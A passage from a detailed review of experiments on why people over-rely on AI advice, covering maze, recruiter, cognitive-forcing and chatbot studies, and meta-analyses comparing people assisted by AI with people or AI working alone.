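In the fourth study, 114 participants each solved hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the reward was higher, which fits the acceptance rule. One cent would have been a weak incentive, because at the usual fee of $4 for 20 minutes it pays for three seconds of work, while 50 cents pays for two and a half minutes. The drawn route reduced over-reliance more than the fifty-fold increase in reward did, by 2.47 compared with 0.93 on the researchers' statistical scale.

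In the last study, the researchers tried to measure the monetary value of the effort that an explanation saves. They had 76 people choose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, to earn 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, to earn fewer. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the lower payment until they could estimate how much the person would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for the drawn route than for the written directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for the drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones.

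The five studies are good evidence that effort and reward affect over-reliance, but they also show how easily researchers can reconcile a failed prediction with the theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the missing effect on medium mazes by suggesting that those mazes were not hard enough. Before the maze studies, they had registered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and they stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large. Afterwards they concluded that the long passages had been easy to skim, and many participants reported skimming or searching them. This explanation is plausible, but if researchers judge a task's difficulty only after seeing the results, no result can count against the theory. Measuring effort separately, as the last study did, avoids this problem.

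Explanations are also unusually useful in mazes, because people can follow a drawn route to check whether the suggested exit is right. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows what influenced a model, but a doctor still has to decide whether the diagnosis is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to put in effort than people doing routine work.

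### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The acceptance rule also implies that people will put in less effort as AI improves, because a more accurate AI meets the threshold more often. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a similar theory. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) summarised the danger as people falling asleep at the wheel, for example when human resource managers put less effort into finding outstanding candidates. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the idea on recruiters in a 2022 working paper.

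Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good enough to interview. The AI gives the recruiter a probability that the candidate is good. The recruiter can act on that probability or make the effort to investigate, which always reveals the right decision. The recruiter's choice therefore follows the acceptance rule for a person who is always right when they try.

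Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and investigating a candidate takes effort worth 0.2. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following its advice is worth 0.75 and investigating is worth 0.80, so the recruiter investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. If the AI improves to 85%, following its advice is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops investigating and is wrong about 15% of candidates. The recruiter is better off with the more accurate AI but makes worse decisions. In the full model, the AI's predictions are more certain for some candidates than for others, and a more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in the uncertain range where investigating is worth the effort. Decisions are perfectly accurate with a useless AI, because the recruiter investigates everyone, and with a flawless one, but less accurate in between.

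Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform, and together they reviewed nearly 8,000 resumes. They were asked to choose candidates for a software position by mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua had built the resumes from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the right answers were known. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

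Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, with a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or with "perfect" recommendations taken from the test scores. The instructions described the AI's quality. Each recruiter reviewed 44 resumes, and any AI recommendation appeared with the resume. The first 12 resumes were practice with feedback, and the first four of those had no AI recommendation. The results cover the last 32 resumes and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

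| Group | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10, including confidence | Seconds per resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Bad AI (75%) | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Good AI (85%) | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

(The figures for the AI groups are statistical estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.)

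Recruiters with the bad AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the good AI. If the two AIs were equally helpful, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The evidence that the bad AI was better comes from the other measure, which gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. On that measure, the difference was close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the adjustments). The benefit appeared mainly among recruiters who described themselves as experienced.

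The result for time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer on each resume than those without AI, counting from when the resume and the recommendation appeared. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as those without AI, and the small difference in the table could easily be chance. They also clicked on about as many sections of each resume. If they had used the AI to save effort, they should have done less than recruiters without AI. Instead, the experiment found that a visibly unreliable AI made people work longer, perhaps because they were more alert or needed extra time to decide whether to believe it.

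The recruiters also did not fit the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer. Without AI they were right only 72% of the time, less often than even the bad AI. Under the acceptance rule, they should have followed either AI even if they hadn't minded the effort. Dell'Acqua points out that the model could allow for imperfect effort, in which case a better AI could still lower accuracy over some range. But this could happen only if people's effort added something to the AI's advice, and on these resumes it added little.

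The economist Jason Collins raised several of these problems in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He noted that the good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it. On that view, the recruiters relied on the AI too little, and a firm would do better to leave a simple prediction task like this one to the AI.

Collins also objected that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as numbers. Recruiters read that the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the bad one had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. They also read that the consultancy named in the job advertisement was "very pleased" with the candidates the good AI had selected, but only "pleased" with the bad AI's. Any of these phrases could have affected how hard the recruiters worked. They could have learned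 little about the AIs' quality from their own experience, because in eight practice cases the good AI would make about one mistake and the bad AI about two. If the wording caused the difference in results, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously. Collins guessed that the accuracy result would not replicate but was more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

The study is still influential, and some accounts overstate its results. Recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than those with none, but Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Collins quotes, that they made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* presents the experiment as foundational research with serious implications for anyone in charge of systems where people and AI share responsibility.

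In a newer fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people made less effort when the AI was confident, as the economic explanation predicts, but this only slightly reduced the quality of the information they gathered themselves. Athey's theory and Dell'Acqua's experiment had suggested that giving people a less precise AI signal can help by keeping them working. In the fact-checking task, however, the benefit of a precise prediction outweighed the lost effort, and people did best when they saw the AI's exact probability.

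## The view that people defer without thinking

A rival explanation is that people who follow wrong advice never weigh effort against accuracy, because seeing the AI's answer keeps them from starting to think about the case. On this view, someone may accept a wrong answer even when checking it would be easy and well paid, since it never occurs to them to check.

The explanation draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking from slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. People make most everyday decisions with System 1 and usually turn to System 2 only when something seems odd or uncertain. They may therefore accept a fluent, confident recommendation before any doubt arises. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI.

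### Early evidence from automation

The idea of automation bias, the habit of using an automated cue as a shortcut, was an early version of this view. In Skitka's experiment with students on a simplified flying task, only one student with the automated aid ignored all six of its wrong instructions, while 23% followed every one, despite having gauges they knew to be accurate. Too much faith in the aid is hard to blame for this, because on average the students guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

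Students with and without the aid reported trying equally hard, and the aid did not improve their tracking of the moving target, so they do not seem to have used it to free up effort for something else. However, the questions about effort asked whether students had tried to respond faster and track better, not how hard they had worked at checking. The students also took part for course credit, so they probably got no reward for accuracy, and the effort-saving view predicts over-reliance in that situation too.

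Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a task that recorded what people looked at. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, and when something failed, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly.

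Manzey and colleagues concluded that people come to follow wrong advice in three ways. Some do not check it, and some check, see that the readings contradict the aid, and follow the aid anyway. Others open the right readings but fail to take in what they show, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also reports that people who verify more make fewer such errors, but that some still err after opening enough information to see that the computer was wrong. The view that people defer to save effort does not easily explain such cases, because these people had already made the effort to look.

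### Making people think before they accept

If people defer because they don't stop to think, an interface that makes them think should help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors question their first impressions. They showed participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

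One group of participants worked without AI. Two others received ordinary advice, which appeared with the photograph and came with an explanation. One of these groups also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three groups had a forcing design:

- participants had to click a button to see the advice;
- participants had to decide first and could then revise their answer;
- participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

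Each participant tried two designs, and 12 meals counted in each. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each of three batches won another $3. The results cover 199 people and combine data from designs of the same type.

| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
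| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but when the AI was wrong, people with forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Since forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, it must have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that people with forcing designs chose the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people given ordinary advice. The designs seem to have made people somewhat less inclined to follow the AI in general, as well as better at catching its mistakes.

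People rated the forcing designs slightly worse than ordinary advice. They found the designs more complex. They also trusted the AI a little less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but those two differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence of a trade-off is that people resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

The benefits also varied with "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, a change that could be chance. The people who gained most also clearly liked the forcing designs less.

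With ordinary advice, people who enjoy thinking chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, since they chose the right ingredient about as rarely, but they chose other wrong ingredients more often. Still, the result does not suggest that enjoying thinking protects people from over-reliance when nothing in the interface prompts them to think.

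Buçinca and colleagues took the drop in over-reliance as evidence that the forcing designs made people think deliberately. But the designs also change how much effort a person can save by deferring to the AI. Someone who must answer before seeing the advice has already done the work, so accepting the AI's answer saves them no effort. Someone who must wait 30 seconds for advice loses no time by thinking in the meantime. Someone who must click for advice has to do a little extra to get it. A person who was deliberately saving effort would therefore also over-rely less with all three designs.

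### Support that adapts to the user

Forcing everyone to think about every case is tiresome, and it may lead people to reject good advice. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a system that chooses the form of support for each question. Participants read about a fictitious person's health, goals and preferences and picked the better of two sets of exercises. The system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both only when the participant asked for them.

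The researchers trained the system in three steps:

1. They had 142 people answer questions with randomly varied support.
2. They sorted the questions into 64 possible situations, defined by the person's need for cognition, initial knowledge and record so far, by the topic, and by whether the AI was right.
3. For each situation, a learning algorithm estimated how often people answered correctly with each form of support, and the system then used the best one.

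The researchers also trained versions to teach people about exercise, but the results were less consistent. They tested the systems in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. In both, people using the version trained to improve their accuracy were right more often than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups using this version also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

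Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is, but in the experiments the system had perfect information about whether the AI was right. This is a serious limitation, and the researchers acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic. With only two options, a system with that information could always recommend the correct one. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which was a poor guide to whether the AI was right in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

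The system also worked mainly by hiding bad advice, not by making people think harder. When the AI was wrong, the system often gave no help or, for people low in need for cognition, offered advice on request. In the training data, those people asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so for them advice on request was nearly the same as no help.

The second experiment produced evidence against the idea that people over-rely on AI because they don't think. Among people low in need for cognition, those who saw only explanations did better on later questions without help than those who also saw recommendations. They had learned more, which suggests that they had thought about what they read. But they also gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. The explanations for wrong choices were true but irrelevant. For example, a person whose goal was flexibility might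 read that running allows exercise at maximum intensity. People may have considered such explanations and found them convincing. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04) and did not appear among people high in need for cognition, so the finding needs repeating.

### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, make the boldest case that people defer without thinking. To the two systems of dual-process theory they add a "System 3", which is the reasoning that AI does outside a person's head. They distinguish two ways of using it. In "cognitive offloading", people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when they use a calculator. In "cognitive surrender", they adopt the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Shaw and Nave argue that people surrender not only to save effort but also because they treat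 the AI's fluent answers as authoritative, and so don't feel the doubt that would normally make them think.

They registered their hypotheses in advance and tested the theory in three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

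Participants with AI had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle, and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification.

| Group | Correct without AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
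| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

(The last two columns cover only puzzles on which participants consulted the chatbot.)

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no AI. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. Across all their puzzles, whether or not they consulted it, they were right 71.0% of the time when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The group without AI was right 45.8% of the time. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence in their answers higher, at 77% on average against 65% for the group without AI, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

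The 80% rate of following wrong advice overstates how much harm the advice did. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it 53% of the time and followed its advice in about 80% of those cases, or on about 42 of every 100 puzzles. But their accuracy was only 14 points below that of people without AI. So in about two thirds of those 42 cases, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, no doubt often with the same tempting answer.

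In Study 2, all 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random, and about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. People consulted the chatbot slightly less often under the time limit (50% of the time, compared with 54%), although Shaw and Nave had expected the limit to increase reliance on AI by cutting deliberation short. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without AI and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it, though part of the drop may come from unfinished puzzles, which counted as wrong. People also seemed less selective under the limit, following right advice less often and wrong advice about as often, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

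Shaw and Nave also argue that accurate AI protects people from time pressure. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was right fell from 80.0% to 71.3% under the time limit. Among people who rarely or never used it, overall accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. But participants chose whether to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In the pooled data from all the studies, accuracy was 13.5 points lower under time pressure, both for people with no AI and for people with an AI that was right.

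Study 3 tested whether people would defer less if they had more reason to be careful. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Together, the bonus and feedback raised the rate of rejecting wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed slightly more of the right advice. Accuracy on puzzles where the AI was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%.

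But people who got the bonus and feedback also did much better without AI, at 64.2% against 42.4%. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 points for the others. That difference could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without AI. Still, there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. The people who got them may have rejected more wrong advice partly because they had worked out more of the answers themselves.

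### How well the puzzles support the theory

Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, giving its answer counted as surrender and giving the right answer counted as offloading. Across the studies, 73% of such cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. This method cannot distinguish a person who copied the answer at once from one who read the justification carefully and was persuaded.

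Copying the chatbot may not have been a mistake in judgement either. It was right about half the time, while people alone were right 46% of the time. Under the acceptance rule, a typical participant who knew the chatbot's true accuracy would have done no worse on average by following it, even if thinking took no effort. In Study 1, people with the chatbot got an average of about 51% right across both kinds of puzzle, slightly more than people without it. Participants also had good reason to expect a better chatbot, since they did not know about the hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice.

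The choice of puzzles also makes results that support the theory more likely. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer that misleads people who rely on intuition, and the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one. Someone whose first thought was 10 cents would have seen the chatbot confidently give the same answer, and would have had little reason to check it. In other tasks, wrong advice may contradict a person's first impression and prompt them to think. For example, a doctor who has just seen a healthy patient might well question an AI that reports a serious illness.

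Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and that people with a higher need for cognition or better scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to. This fits their theory, but it also fits the effort-saving view, because all three differences would affect the choice of a person who weighed effort against accuracy. Someone who trusts AI thinks its answer is more likely to be right, someone who enjoys thinking finds it less of a burden, and someone who is good at puzzles has more to gain from solving them.

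Study 3 combined the bonus with feedback, so it cannot separate their effects. The bonus made right answers more valuable, while the feedback could show people that the chatbot was often wrong, and either could have made them more careful. An experiment with four groups (bonus, feedback, both and neither) would distinguish the two. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that financial incentives without such feedback reduced the use of AI advice but did not stop people from deferring to it.

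### Telling unthinking deference from effort-saving

To tell the two views apart, researchers need a situation where people who weigh effort against accuracy would reject the advice, but people who defer without thinking would accept it.

| Situation | A person saving effort | A person deferring without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One case pays far more than the next | Checks the valuable case more carefully | Treats both alike |
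| A glance would reveal the mistake, but nothing draws attention to it | Looks and rejects the advice | Accepts it without looking |
| The evidence against the advice is already open on the screen | Uses it | Fails to take it in |

Existing experiments come close to these tests. In the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher reward reduced over-reliance, which is evidence against the strongest form of the view that people defer without thinking. But each reward applied to half a session, so participants may have decided once per half how careful to be and then stopped thinking about it. When blue colouring exposed wrong routes, checking took almost no effort and nobody was misled. However, the colour was also a warning that might have prompted deliberate thought.

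Students could read Skitka's gauges at a glance, and the gauges had no warning of that sort, but students still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. An experimenter could repeat the task with a large bonus for accuracy and no second task. If people still followed the aid over gauges they knew to be accurate, the effort of checking would be a poor explanation.

Records of what people open, like those in the life-support simulation, would also help. Someone who doesn't open the readings may be saving effort or may not have thought of checking. If they open more readings when a case pays more, they are probably weighing the effort against the pay. Saving effort is a weaker explanation for someone who opens the readings and still misses the contradiction, unless interpreting them is the tiring part. An experimenter could test that by making the readings easier to interpret.

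Both views could be right at different times. A person might sensibly decide early on that the AI is good enough and that checking is not worth the effort, and then follow it out of habit. An experimenter could test for this by mixing 1-cent and 50-cent cases at random and showing the reward with each one. A person acting out of habit would check both kinds equally often.

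## Are assisted people more accurate than people or AI alone?

On average, people assisted by AI are more accurate than people working alone (augmentation), but not more accurate than the better of the person or the AI alone (synergy). Researchers can therefore conclude that AI advice helps or that it hurts, depending on which comparison they make.

### The experiments up to 2023

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues compared assisted people with both people alone and AI alone. They pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers, which they selected from an initial 5,126. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, because one experiment could test several kinds of advice or measure performance in several ways.

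The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, a g of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points.

| Assisted people compared with | Tasks | g | 95% interval |
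|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of people and AI | Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of people and AI | Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of people and AI | People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of people and AI | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

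If scores had a spread of 10 points, assisted people would score about 6 points more than people alone and about 2 points less than the better of people alone and AI alone. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. The gain in tasks such as writing or making images could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

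The figure of 0.64 may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, a common sign that researchers did not publish disappointing results. The comparison with the better of people and AI showed no such sign. But that comparison is slightly too strict, because its baseline is the higher of two imprecise averages, which is more likely to be an overestimate.

The loss also varied by publication year. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, considered separately, showed no overall gain or loss compared with people or AI alone, whichever was better (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

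### Why it matters who is better alone

The clearest pattern in the table, in its last two rows, is that assisted people achieved synergy where people alone were better than the AI, but fell well short of the AI where it was better. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis did not measure how well people judged the advice.

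Much of the pattern could arise without any difference in judgement, because synergy is measured against whichever performs better alone, people or the AI. When people are better, any improvement on their own performance counts as synergy. When the AI is better, people can improve a great deal with its help and still do worse than the AI alone. People gained more from assistance when the AI was better (0.74) than when they were better themselves (0.46).

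In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues compared, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose someone who switches at these rates gets 75 of 100 yes/no cases right alone, and works in turn with three AIs of different accuracy.

| AI alone | Cases only the person gets right | Cases only the AI gets right | Person with AI | Change from person alone | Difference from the better of the two |
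|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 15 | 76.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| 80 | 13 | 18 | 78.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| 95 | 2 | 22 | 82.1 | +7.1 | −12.9 |

The person judges advice equally well in all three rows but achieves synergy only with the weakest AI. As the AI improves, augmentation grows, but so does the shortfall from the AI's own score. The meta-analysis found the same pattern. Because the pattern can appear when judgment of advice doesn't change, it is not evidence that better performers are better judges of advice. Researchers would have to compare people's switching rates across tasks to test that.

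Let *P* be the number of cases that only the person gets right and *A* the number that only the AI gets right. Let *r* be the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and *w* the rate at which they switch when only they are right. Assisted people beat people alone when *rA* > *wP*, and they beat the AI alone when (1 − *w*)*P* > (1 − *r*)*A*. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, *A* equals *P*, and both conditions become *r* > *w*. Even a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong is then enough for assisted people to beat both, provided that the person and the AI make some different mistakes.

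This may explain why experts with AI do better than either alone when both perform at similar, high levels, as Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) concluded from a review of 44 articles on controlled experiments. If so, the benefit depends on how close their performance is, and a person who is far better than the AI has little to gain from it.

### Hotel reviews and birds

To illustrate their hypothesis, Vaccaro and colleagues used two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*.

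| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people were bad at spotting fake reviews and therefore at deciding when to trust the AI, while people who could identify birds knew when to overrule it. The details of the experiment only partly support this.

The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately built in its mistakes. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases of one difficult type and one of five of another. Among reviews, the difficult types were very short ones and ones with more than three exclamation marks. Among birds, they were two similar species of wren and two of woodpecker. Participants read that the AI was 90% accurate. One group saw only its predictions, and another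 also saw a warning on each difficult case about how often the AI failed on that type.

The 69% and 90% figures match the groups that saw the warnings. Those groups were more accurate than unassisted people by about 14 points on reviews and about 8 points on birds. People who saw only the predictions did not clearly improve on either task. The bird result is therefore an example of synergy from recommendations with targeted warnings, not from recommendations alone.

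The review task supports the idea that people used the advice badly. Each review was either real or fake, so a warning that the AI was right only 20% of the time meant that the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. If participants had accepted every prediction without a warning and reversed every prediction with one, they would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews. In practice, the warnings made no clear difference on the difficult reviews, and helped mainly because people followed the AI more often on the others.

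The bird results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. People without AI could tell the two woodpeckers apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's predictions did significantly worse. Accuracy recovered among those who also saw the warnings. Being able to identify the birds was not enough to make people overrule the AI when it was wrong.

A third task, classifying satellite images, gives mixed evidence. Working alone, people were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but assistance did not significantly change their overall accuracy. They did, however, correct the AI's mistakes on difficult images without being warned, as the hypothesis predicts. Each group had only about 25 people, and the gain on birds was barely significant (p = 0.048), so the results from these tasks are inconclusive.

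### What an average can hide

The results differed widely between experiments. The statistic I² is the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences in the effect rather than chance. In the 2024 meta-analysis, I² was 93.8% for the comparison with people alone and 97.7% for the comparison with the better of people and AI.

An I² above 90% means that the experiments were not all measuring one common effect. The effects need not be far apart in absolute terms, because large experiments give such precise estimates that even modest differences between them produce a high I². But the average does depend on which experiments are pooled, so the reported synergy of −0.23 partly reflects researchers' choice of tasks. If half of the results had come from tasks where people were better than the AI, the average would have been close to zero (halfway between 0.46 and −0.54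 is −0.04).

The interval from −0.39 to −0.07 shows the uncertainty about the average, and the result of the next experiment could easily fall outside it. An organisation deciding whether to give its staff AI advice would learn more from a few experiments on similar work than from the overall average.

### Newer results for generative AI

In their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and removing eight unusual ones changes it to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. I² was again above 90% for both comparisons.

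The update only partly reproduces the earlier difference between tasks where people do better alone and tasks where AI does. People improved a lot with AI's help when the AI alone outperformed them, but not when they outperformed the AI. In the second case, synergy means doing better than people alone, so the update gives little support to the earlier finding of substantial synergy there. The researchers treat these subgroup results as exploratory because the experiments differed in many other ways.

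AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI auditor found no errors in the numbers extracted from another 30 papers, but it could have missed some errors for the same reasons the other agents made them. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are well behind current ones.

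### What explanations add

Many designers hope that people will make better use of a recommendation if they can see the reasons for it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments on this question ("XAI" means "explainable AI"). Haag measured only the share of decisions that were right, not speed.

People who received explained recommendations did better than people without AI by 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who received recommendations without explanations by only 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore came from the recommendation. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it highlighted important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

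The small benefit of explanations may be even smaller than estimated. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers described how they assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards, and whether they could have chosen which results to report.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding an explanation (g) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
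| High | 0.28 |

The differences between these levels were statistically significant (p = 0.02), though only four experiments had a high risk of bias. Without those four, the average gain falls to 0.07 and could be zero (interval −0.01 to 0.15). The low-risk experiments alone provide no clear evidence that explanations improve accuracy.

Poor methods do not, however, seem to explain why people with AI advice do better than people without it. Experiments with a low risk of bias reported a larger gain over unassisted people (0.62) than those with some concerns about bias (0.37), although that difference could be due to chance.

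Vaccaro and colleagues' updated results were more favourable to explanations, with people gaining more from AI that explained its answers. But they compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, which is a stronger test of the explanation's own effect.

### Chatbots and medical questions

In most of these experiments, the recommendation simply appears on the screen. People who consult a chatbot have to describe their problem first, and then pick out the useful advice from its replies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. ("LLMs" are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

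Each participant read one or two medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone received a fixed £2.25.

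| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group did no worse than people assisted by the AI at choosing a course of action, and did significantly better at naming a relevant condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies they named one a little under half the time. The AI alone was far better than people at naming relevant conditions, but it did not make the people who used it more accurate.

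Both of the trial's baselines were hard for assisted people to beat. The models alone received the whole scenario in the doctors' words, which a patient at home could not have given them. The control group could search the internet, so the trial compared chatbots with another source of help. People with no help might have done worse than either group.

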